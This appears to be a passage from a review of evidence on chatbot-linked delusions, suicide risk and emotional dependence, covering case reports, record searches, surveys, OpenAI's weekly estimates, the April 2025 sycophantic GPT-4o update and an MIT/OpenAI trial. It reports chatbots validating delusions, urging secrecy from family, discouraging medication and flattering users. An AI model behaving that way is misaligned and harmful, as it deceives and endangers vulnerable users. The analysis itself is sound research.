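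Someone who mistakes ELIZA for an attentive listener, but would admit the mistake if asked, is not deluded. The closest example to a delusion in Weizenbaum's evidence is his 1966 remark that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. This suggests that they held the belief firmly, but hardly anyone in 1966 had met a program that could hold a conversation, so they could doubt the explanation without resisting obvious proof.

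He probably used the word in its everyday sense (claim 1), in which case the sentence is correct but describes something that wasn't hard to foresee in 1976. In the clinical sense (claim 2), it would be a bold forecast about healthy people and very short contact. The cases psychiatrists have described since then mostly involve weeks of heavy use, patients with known risk factors, or both.

### Østergaard's editorial of 2023

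Østergaard published his warning in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. He asked in the title whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, and he proposed two ways they might. First, talking to a chatbot gives the impression of "a real person at the other end" (quoted in Briefly's *The Emerging Problem of "AI Psychosis"*), although the user knows nobody is there. He thought the strain of holding both ideas could fuel delusions in people prone to them. Second, as *The Parallel Consultation* summarises it, few people understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoia.

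He also invented examples of what psychiatrists might see. In one, a patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a patient had stayed up all night with the chatbot, developed a plan to save the planet from carbon emissions, and emailed it to Al Gore.

Østergaard specified who was at risk and what the delusions would be about, but he did not say when they would occur or estimate how many people would be affected. His warning is claim 18 on the list: chatbots will trigger or worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis (Østergaard, August 2023). The claim is narrower than claim 2 because it does not cover healthy people. It had some precedent in the Belgian newspaper report, published five months earlier, about the man who used Chai. Østergaard is quoted in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*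 as saying that his warning began as a "gut feeling" after he had experimented with ChatGPT.

In August 2025 Østergaard published a follow-up to his 2023 editorial. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, reports that users, relatives and journalists had been emailing him about very long chats that turned unusual ideas into fixed convictions. Monthly views of the editorial had risen from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. The views mostly measure publicity, and people with such a story would naturally write to the psychiatrist known for predicting it. Østergaard said he was "quite certain" that chatbots were a cause, but added that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it.

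Dolan also credits the 2023 editorial with the idea that a chatbot's agreement feeds the delusion, now the usual explanation. In *Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), Østergaard instead cites his 2025 follow-up for that idea. The passages that others quote from the 2023 editorial are about realism and opacity. He therefore seems to have predicted the outcome correctly but to have settled on the leading mechanism only after people began to report cases.

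### Three patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She was badly short of sleep after being on call when she began using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

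Over another sleepless night she gave ChatGPT details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces of him online and described "digital resurrection tools" she could use to build something that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it told her she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. She knew well how language models work, but that knowledge did not protect her, just as it had not protected Lemoine.

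Doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotics, and she went home after seven days without delusions. The delusions returned three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and after she had again slept little, this time because of air travel. ChatGPT now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this second episode supports the view that the chatbot was coincidental, but they still conclude from the log of the first episode that it helped to form her delusions. The second episode does not rule this out, because a belief that has taken hold once may need less encouragement to return.

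*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He spent much of that week talking to GPT-4o about his "spiritual awakening". In the transcript he gave his doctors, ChatGPT told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that he might be "a prototype for what's next". When he asked what mania was, it suggested that manic people usually lack insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care.

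He at first refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department, partly on ChatGPT's advice. This is a clear example of claim 3, that people will put a computer's judgment above human judgment. Doctors detained him, treated him and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and he recovered over several weeks. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

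A Danish case most closely matches claim 2. A man in his twenties was finishing a master's thesis in 2025 when he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. He felt that ChatGPT knew him. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT supported these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted several politicians, like the imaginary patient who emailed Al Gore, and his family took him to hospital. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

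The patient believes he would never have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrist and Østergaard agree. They may be right, but none of the three is well placed to judge. The patient publicly linked his illness to ChatGPT only after reading a newspaper article about such cases, and Østergaard had predicted them. The man was also under strain from serious illness in his family and an injury that kept him from exercising. A clean psychiatric history is weaker evidence at his age than at 60, because psychotic illnesses often first appear in adolescence and early adulthood. Seven months is too short to rule out another episode unrelated to a chatbot.

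Other reports describe psychosis that may have had a physical cause, which a headline could easily leave out. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with grandiose delusions, but she also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which point to a possible physical illness. Pierre and colleagues mention a person who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The cause was apparently poisoning, which could have happened whatever the patient thought of the chatbot.

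### Searches of health records

Case reports describe only patients whom someone chose to write about. Searching a whole hospital system's records avoids that selection, but it finds only what staff recorded.

Østergaard and two colleagues searched about 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them independently judged whether each note was compatible with harm from chatbot use, and they settled on 38 patients. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example for company or to learn about their illness.

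The search found one relevant note in about 59,000, largely because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard told NR Times, in *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, that the cases were "the tip of the iceberg", but that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the rise in such notes. The count may also be too high, because the criteria for harm included patients for whom a chatbot was merely the object of a delusion. Some of the eleven may have had delusions about ChatGPT that its responses did nothing to encourage.

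*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, an American study, separates the two situations. It covers 578,058 records of 215,712 patients, from December 2022 to April 2026. Of the 73 patients who remained after screening by software and by hand, the researchers classified 28 as having "AI psychosis", 28 as having psychotic ideas that involved AI, and 17 as having had neutral interactions. The first group makes up 0.013 per cent of the patients who received mental health care (28 / 215,712). In the Danish study, the share with delusions is 0.02 per cent (11 / 53,974).

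The two percentages are close, but neither measures how often chatbots cause delusions, because most clinicians in these years had no reason to record chatbot use, and the denominators are patients in care, not chatbot users. The American raters agreed on 86.1 per cent of their classifications, so a few different decisions could noticeably change a group of 28. Of those 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that makes up only about 56 per cent of the months studied. That might be because GPT-4o was worse than earlier models, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and more doctors had heard of the problem.

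Collections of chat logs are far more detailed but much more selective. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs from 19 people, all of whom said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Such a sample can show what these conversations have in common, but not how many similar conversations ended harmlessly.

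### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

Most accounts of how the delusions developed start with ordinary use. The Danish patient had used ChatGPT for mundane tasks, and Shah and Morrin's patient trusted AI because he had relied on it at home and at work for years. Barnes expected people to come to trust an "assistant bot" in this way (claim 17).

Next, the user offers an odd idea, perhaps tentatively, but cautious wording does not seem to protect them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes tests by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts to several models. All the models could reinforce the thoughts to some degree, and were more likely to when the delusion was only implied. A chatbot may recognise an explicit claim of persecution as a symptom but treat a hint of it as an ordinary question.

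The model then agrees and elaborates. The three patients' logs are good evidence that this happens, and Østergaard got similar replies from ChatGPT by pretending to be at least mildly manic. ChatGPT praised his energy, helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets. He admits that he was trying to prove a point and may have steered its replies. When he revealed the test, ChatGPT described the danger accurately, so it could identify the problem when asked.

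A chatbot's agreement can greatly strengthen a false belief in someone who otherwise reasons correctly, if he overestimates how well the chatbot distinguishes true ideas from false ones. Suppose a man gives his theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. He thinks ChatGPT endorses true ideas 90 per cent of the time and false ones 30 per cent of the time, so each endorsement should triple his odds. After five endorsements, if he treats them as independent, the odds are 243 to 99, or a 71 per cent chance. But if ChatGPT in fact endorses true and false ideas equally often, its agreement isn't evidence for the theory, and he should still be at 1 per cent. A clinical delusion requires something more, since the person also holds on to the belief when relatives and doctors object.

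Long conversations and memory are thought to help sustain the belief, because the model's earlier agreement stays in the text it works from and stored notes can bring the belief into a new session. OpenAI's concession about its safeguards in long conversations makes this plausible, but the clinical evidence is weaker than it is for the effect of the chatbot's agreement. The logged exchanges were long, but none of the three cases establishes whether memory between sessions made a difference.

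Finally, the user stops listening to people who might disagree. Shah and Morrin's patient recalled ignoring his family, friends and doctors, and ChatGPT had encouraged the Danish patient to be secretive. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues warn in *Delusions by design?* (2026) that chatbots may validate persecutory or grandiose ideas and blur the boundaries of reality. The gradual move away from shared reality is sometimes called "epistemic drift".

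This account gives less weight to mind attribution than Weizenbaum or Østergaard did at first. The three patients treated ChatGPT less as a person than as an authority or a route to hidden knowledge. Pierre and colleagues call this attitude "deification" and cite research in which trust in language models depended on how intelligent people thought the models were, not on how humanlike. If that is right, reminding users that a chatbot is not a person would not address this attitude, because a user can agree and still believe that the machine knows more than any doctor.

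A chatbot may not need to agree with a user's delusions to do harm. All three patients were manic or possibly manic, and Østergaard suggests that a chatbot could worsen mania by matching a user's excitement, keeping up with racing thoughts, or keeping the person awake. Two of the three had slept very little, so a chatbot that kept them up all night might have harmed them even if it had disagreed with them.

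### The sceptics' case

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. In one group of 228 patients with psychosis, 201 had delusions, and 104 of those had delusions about technology. The odds of this rose by about 15 per cent with each later year of admission. Someone who would once have believed the radio was sending them messages may now believe ChatGPT is, without being any more ill. On this view, doctors are seeing an existing illness with a new theme, and publicity about "AI psychosis" makes them more likely to notice it.

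Pierre and colleagues reply that chatbots, unlike radios, respond to the user. Ms. A's chatbot produced new material for her delusion and reassured her about it, which no television presenter could have done. This difference is real, but patients may not need a reply to become delusional. People develop firm delusions about radios, so a chatbot's agreement could become part of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Ms. A's second episode fits this objection better than her first.

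It can also be hard to tell whether the psychosis or the chatbot use came first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He started spending most evenings with a chatbot only after his doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment. Without their notes from before that change, it might have looked as if a chatbot had made him ill. Early psychosis often involves withdrawal and sleeplessness, either of which could lead a person to talk to a chatbot at night. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* likewise notes that people at higher risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways.

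Even when heavy use starts late, a chatbot could still prolong an illness or interfere with treatment. Late heavy use therefore counts against claim 2 but not against the "worsen" half of claim 18, for which the logs provide fairly strong evidence. One well-documented case, a Danish patient, supports the claim that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic, but there is considerable doubt about that claim.

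"AI psychosis" is also not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use it only as a descriptive label and make no causal claim. Doctors gave the three patients established diagnoses: unspecified psychosis, a manic episode caused by drugs, and a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Because there is no separate diagnosis, researchers decide for themselves which patients to count. Chatbots could still be harmful, since sleep loss can bring on mania without having a disease named after it.

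In a drug trial, researchers would test for cause by withdrawing the suspected drug and perhaps giving it again. The case reports contain rough versions of this test, all confounded. Ms. A relapsed after she went back to a chatbot, but her medication and sleep had also changed. Shah and Morrin's patient improved after his doctors restricted his use of ChatGPT, but he was also sleeping, taking an antipsychotic and staying off drugs. The Danish patient kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital and seemed to improve anyway, but he later said he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out.

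*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a plan by UCSF and Stanford University to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. This may provide better evidence on timing, because dated messages could show whether a belief appeared before or after the chatbot first endorsed it, and whether the patient had already stopped sleeping. To estimate how much the endorsement mattered, the researchers would also need data on similar patients whose chatbots had disagreed with them.

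## Surveys, chat logs and company figures: how common the problems are

Court files and case reports cover people who died, killed someone or fell ill, and leave out those who used the same chatbot without coming to harm. Surveys and usage data cover users in general, so they can give the share affected, such as one user in ten or one in a thousand. They offer less detail, because a survey gets only a few short answers from each person and a company's count depends on software that sorts millions of messages.

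### Surveys of mind attribution

In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that most people in a US survey attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. Participants answered on a scale, so this majority could include very few people who believe ChatGPT is conscious. In a later study from the same group, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, the scale ran from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Someone who thinks ChatGPT is very unlikely to be conscious, but would not rule it out, might choose 10, which still attributes some consciousness to it. Some press coverage made the finding sound like a settled belief, as in the title of Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

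Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 adults representative of the US population and 582 AI researchers. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view on the world, which includes seeing, hearing, and feeling pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated the chance that an AI system with such experience already existed. The median answer was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers.

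The public's average was higher, at 16 per cent, so a minority must have given large numbers. That minority cannot have been very big, because if a third of the public had answered 50 per cent, the average would have been nearly 17 even with everyone else at zero. The researchers' answers were just as skewed, with an average of 12 per cent, so slightly more people in Lemoine's field may have shared his view than the reaction to him suggested.

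A loosely worded survey question can produce a misleading result. In May 2026, 68 per cent of 1,000 Americans agreed at least somewhat that non-human entities, "e.g., animals, nature, or robots", experience feelings, according to Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026). Someone who believes dogs feel fear could agree, whatever they think of robots.

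People seem surprisingly little swayed when a chatbot claims to be sentient. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a test in which people's average rating of an AI's sentience rose from 9.5 to only 15.1 after it made that claim. Other cues may be more persuasive. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites a survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make a language model seem conscious. But the same cue raised some respondents' ratings and lowered others', so a reply like Replika's "I might be" could draw one user in and put another off.

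Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who often used tools like ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT than less frequent users did. The finding gives no sign that the impression wears off with practice, the way Weizenbaum expected it to wear off with explanation. It has at least two possible explanations. Long use may make a chatbot seem more like a person, or people who already see a chatbot as a person may enjoy using it more.

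After the Lemoine affair, Mitchell predicted that more and more people would perceive consciousness in these systems. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reads recent studies as showing that people are increasingly ready to do so, though they still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things. The surveys described here cannot confirm the trend because each used a different question. Measuring a change of opinion requires asking similar people the same question several years in a row.

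### Whether an answer is a belief

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) distinguishes ten attitudes behind statements that a chatbot is conscious, some of which involve no belief that it is. A company may hint that its product has feelings because this attracts customers. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of a Replika forum may call the chatbot conscious out of loyalty to the group. Other people imagine that a chatbot is conscious, as they would with a cartoon character, or decide to treat it as conscious in case it is.

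The next group sincerely say they believe it, but their other reactions don't fit that belief. They are followed by people who do believe it. Peters separates believers who would change their minds if shown good evidence from those who explain the evidence away. The belief may be quite reasonable for someone who has just encountered a very fluent chatbot and knows nothing about how it works. Only the last two of the ten attitudes are delusions.

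Weizenbaum feared that people would become harmfully attached to computers and defer to their judgment (claim 3). Someone who picks 30 on a survey scale and never thinks about it again is not in danger of doing either. The surveys therefore support claim 1, that ordinary people readily credit a program with understanding, only in a weak sense, and they provide almost no evidence about claim 3.

Behaviour is ambiguous too, so observing what people do does not fully solve the problem. A message can affect someone who would deny, if asked, that anybody meant it. Peters infers from the deaths of Sewell Setzer and the Belgian man who used Chai that both "arguably believed" the chatbot could understand them. Yet Roose reported that Setzer knew he was talking to a program, and Replika users have felt guilty towards a companion they described as not real.

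In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, a majority of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, whereas most of the researchers did not. Someone who holds the public's view and gets what feels like good therapy from ChatGPT can conclude either that ChatGPT has experiences or that what they got wasn't really therapy. Some users may therefore come to attribute a mind to ChatGPT because it helped them.

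### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates for teenagers vary even more with the question. Knox and colleagues report that Common Sense Media, which advises families on media, estimated in 2025 that 52 per cent of American teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month. That autumn, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 16 per cent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice.

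Both estimates could be accurate. A teenager who acts out an adventure with a Character.AI pirate is using a companion product, but might describe it as using a chatbot for fun, as 47 per cent of Pew's respondents did. The larger number better indicates how many teenagers come across these products. The smaller ones, including the 12 per cent (about one pupil in eight), better indicate how many look to a chatbot for comfort.

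Only a minority of adults still use chatbots for company. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 Americans in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49 per cent used chatbots. Ten per cent of all adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4 per cent for companionship, or 20 and 8 per cent of chatbot users. Far more people used ChatGPT (44 per cent) than Character.AI, the best-known companion app (3 per cent). If even a small share of ChatGPT's users confide in it, they may outnumber all of Character.AI's users.

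Age makes a large difference. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives these shares of all US adults from the same survey:

| Age | Emotional support or advice | Companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |

Barnes's scenarios for 2026 ranged from about 5 per cent of the population using romantic chatbots to 30 per cent of young single people using one regularly. Pew's companionship figures, which cover friendship as well as romance, are still close to the low end of that range. However, some people may be too embarrassed to report their use, and a study of Character.AI shows that asking people directly can miss much of it.

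### Heavy use and well-being

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. When participants had to choose one main reason for using it, 11.8 per cent chose companionship. But when they described their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51.0 per cent used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who also donated their chats, 92.9 per cent had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

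The first figure is probably too low, since people who start using a chatbot for entertainment may keep using it for company. The other two may be too high. On a site built for role-play, "my boyfriend" may refer to a character in a story, and 68.0 per cent of the donated sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play. The donors also gave about 20 sessions each (4,664 / 237), so a donor could easily have had at least one companionable conversation.

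Participants' reasons for using Character.AI mattered more to their well-being than how much they used it. More intensive users reported higher well-being on average, which counts against the simplest version of claim 8, that excessive use of chatbots will lower users' well-being. Participants who named companionship as their main reason reported lower well-being, by roughly half a standard deviation. The gap was wider among companionship users who chatted intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

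Cause could run in either direction. Participants with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were slightly more likely to use Character.AI for company, so some were probably unhappy before they started. The researchers measured everyone only once, so they could not tell who had become happier or unhappier since installing the app. They also surveyed only active users, and may have missed people who stopped using the app because it made them miserable. Still, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that isolated people who used chatbots for company were doing better than other isolated people, as one would expect if chatbots made up for a lack of friends.

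Most chatbot users see no effect on themselves. Gottfried and colleagues asked users whether chatbots helped or hurt their happiness, and 74 per cent said neither, 16 per cent said they helped and 9 per cent said they hurt. For relationships with other people, 13 per cent said chatbots helped and 15 per cent said they hurt, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. Most of these people use chatbots to look things up or to work, so we can learn little from their answers about the few who depend on one for comfort. Users may also not report a friendship that is fading too slowly for them to notice.

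Log studies can mislead in a different way, because readers easily mistake what the percentages refer to. Iyer (2025), in *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'*, summarises a study of 35,290 excerpts from conversations between Replika and 10,149 users. Harassment and violence make up 34.3 per cent of cases, "relational transgression" such as manipulation or coercive control 25.9 per cent, and substance abuse and self-harm 7.4 per cent. The six categories add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding, so these are evidently shares of the harmful cases, not of all the conversations. The study is a good catalogue of the kinds of harmful reply that Replika has produced, but it does not measure how often Replika produces them.

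### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Only the companies can count these problems across all their users. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of users, but not the number, who showed signs of serious trouble in their conversations with ChatGPT in a given week. *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the shares can be converted into numbers of people.

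| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added to get a total. Multiplying a row by 52 does not give a yearly figure either, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. The number of people who talked about suicide over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI's post includes no data that would narrow this range.

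OpenAI produced its estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and how the model should respond, checking them with outside clinicians, and applying them to real traffic. It warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved. The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare. Suppose that 500 users in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,500 of the others, which is another 400 people. It would report 800 users, or 0.08 per cent, when the true share was 0.05 per cent, and half of the people it flagged would show no such signs. OpenAI acknowledges that false positives occur but gives no error rates, and does not say whether it corrected the published shares for them.

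The estimates are also based on signs in users' messages, not on diagnoses. They may include a novelist working on a suicidal character and miss someone in real danger who asks only about homework. Most importantly, they indicate how many distressed people use ChatGPT, but not how many of them it helped or made distressed. Any conversational product with hundreds of millions of users will receive many desperate messages.

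The third row is the closest measure of emotional dependence, because the criterion in OpenAI's guide is exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Its figure, 0.15 per cent, is about a fiftieth of the 8 per cent of American chatbot users who told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship. The two figures cover different people and periods, and OpenAI has an interest in a low one, but it still seems likely that most people who seek company from a chatbot do not become dependent in this sense. Even so, hundreds of thousands of people or more do become dependent.

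OpenAI published the estimates alongside an improved version of GPT-5. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its automated graders rated 92 per cent of the new version's replies acceptable, against 27 per cent for the version released in August 2025. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50 to 97 per cent. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 27 per cent figure does not describe ordinary use, and the company was assessing its own product. Outside clinicians also found 39 to 52 per cent fewer bad replies from the new version than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another in only 71 to 77 per cent of ratings. If the improvement is close to as large as OpenAI believes, much of the earlier behaviour was avoidable, which supports the ethics critics' view that companies' choices deserve as much attention as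 the technology.

### How many users would die anyway

About 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 were roughly a tenth of the world's population. If they had the same risk as everyone else, and ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, about 70,000 of its users would die by suicide in a year, or more than 190 a day.

ChatGPT users don't have quite the same suicide risk as the general population. Young children rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, which raises the rate among users. Old people have high suicide rates in many countries and also use chatbots less, which lowers it. Users' countries, incomes and health matter too. But if the estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the figure is still between 35,000 and 140,000.

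Suppose that one in ten of these people, or 7,000 a year, had talked to ChatGPT about how they felt, and that in one of every hundred such cases it gave a reply that would horrify anyone who read it later. Each year, 70 families would then find a shocking chat log after a death, even if the chatbot had not changed the outcome for anyone. That is more than all the suits coordinated in California by December 2026, so the number of suits alone cannot prove that ChatGPT has increased suicide.

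It cannot rule out an increase either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1 per cent, about 700 more people would die each year. Most of these deaths would never lead to a lawsuit or a news story, because nobody would look at the chat log or suspect a connection. The worldwide total would rise by 0.1 per cent, too little to notice in national statistics, which depend on how well each country records its deaths. A 1 per cent reduction would be just as hard to see in the statistics and would leave even less trace elsewhere, because a suicide that doesn't happen leads to no court case. In a rare piece of evidence for such a benefit, about 30 Replika users told Maples and colleagues that the app had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts.

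Harm and benefit can also occur together. Suppose ChatGPT causes 300 deaths a year and prevents 500. Fewer people would die overall, but 300 families would still be right that ChatGPT caused their relative's death, and the 500 prevented deaths would not excuse the company if better safeguards could have saved the other 300 people. To find the overall effect, researchers would need to compare death rates between users and otherwise similar non-users, or between groups of users who received a safer version at different times.

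Assuming again that ChatGPT has no effect on suicide rates, about 1,350 of its users would die by suicide in an average week, some without ever having mentioned it to ChatGPT. That is fewer than one death for every 800 of the 1.2 million people whose conversations, by OpenAI's figure, contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most people who write such messages survive the week, so there is usually time for a good or bad reply to make a difference.

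### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Usage data rarely show why a chatbot behaves as it does. One exception was an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days and then explained what it thought had gone wrong.

In the last stage of training, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer more agreeable replies, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations seemed to worsen the effect in some cases.

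The finished model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the update because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

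This is the closest match so far between a safety warning and a documented event. Barnes predicted in 2021 that systems trained on naive customer feedback would tell people what they wanted to hear (claim 15), and OpenAI's model became more flattering after the company added customer feedback. Customers' approval also helped the model pass the final check before launch. Perez and colleagues had found sycophancy in models that had never learned from ratings, which fits OpenAI's account of an existing tendency that another signal had restrained.

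The match with Barnes's prediction is tentative. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much the new signal contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and described learning from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of its normal method, so it is less clear how new the signal was. Nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the training with and without the signal. Testing the other half of Barnes's prediction, that such systems would reinforce what users already believe, requires evidence about users' opinions, and OpenAI published none.

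The update also explains little about the deaths and delusions linked to ChatGPT. It was available for less than a week, whereas most of the users involved had been talking to the chatbot for weeks or months, with versions that OpenAI regarded as more balanced. If sycophancy contributed to their troubles, it was mainly the ordinary sycophancy of those versions, which OpenAI did not withdraw.

OpenAI wrote that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Weidinger and colleagues had warned in 2021 that people would turn to human-like chatbots for such help (claim 7). The episode also resembles the feedback tampering that Kenton and colleagues described the same year (claim 11). OpenAI's expert testers had roughly the role of the outside raters that Kenton and colleagues had suggested, but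 the company overruled the testers.

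## Controlled experiments on dependence, manipulation and persuasion

OpenAI could estimate how many people seemed too attached to ChatGPT in a given week, but could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused the attachment. Experiments can answer this kind of question because researchers randomly assign participants to chatbots. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike, so a difference between them at the end probably comes from the chatbot. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assigned at random. In the best-known trial, they did not assign how long each person talked, and the most worrying results concern the time people spent talking.

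### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Seven of the authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice, and an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive) with three kinds of conversation. Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest chose their own.

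Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use. The dependence score reflects distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. A person can have both without coming to harm, so a high score does not by itself show emotional dependence in the sense used so far. Few people scored high, and the average after the first week was 1.45, near the bottom of the scale.

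The differences between the assigned groups were small. People assigned the engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent (a coefficient of -0.11) and slightly less lonely (-0.03) than those assigned text, and the results for the neutral voice were similar (-0.07 and -0.04). People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier (0.03) but slightly less dependent (-0.06) than people who chose their own topics. The coefficients seem to be in scale points, in which case hardly anyone would notice such differences in their own life.

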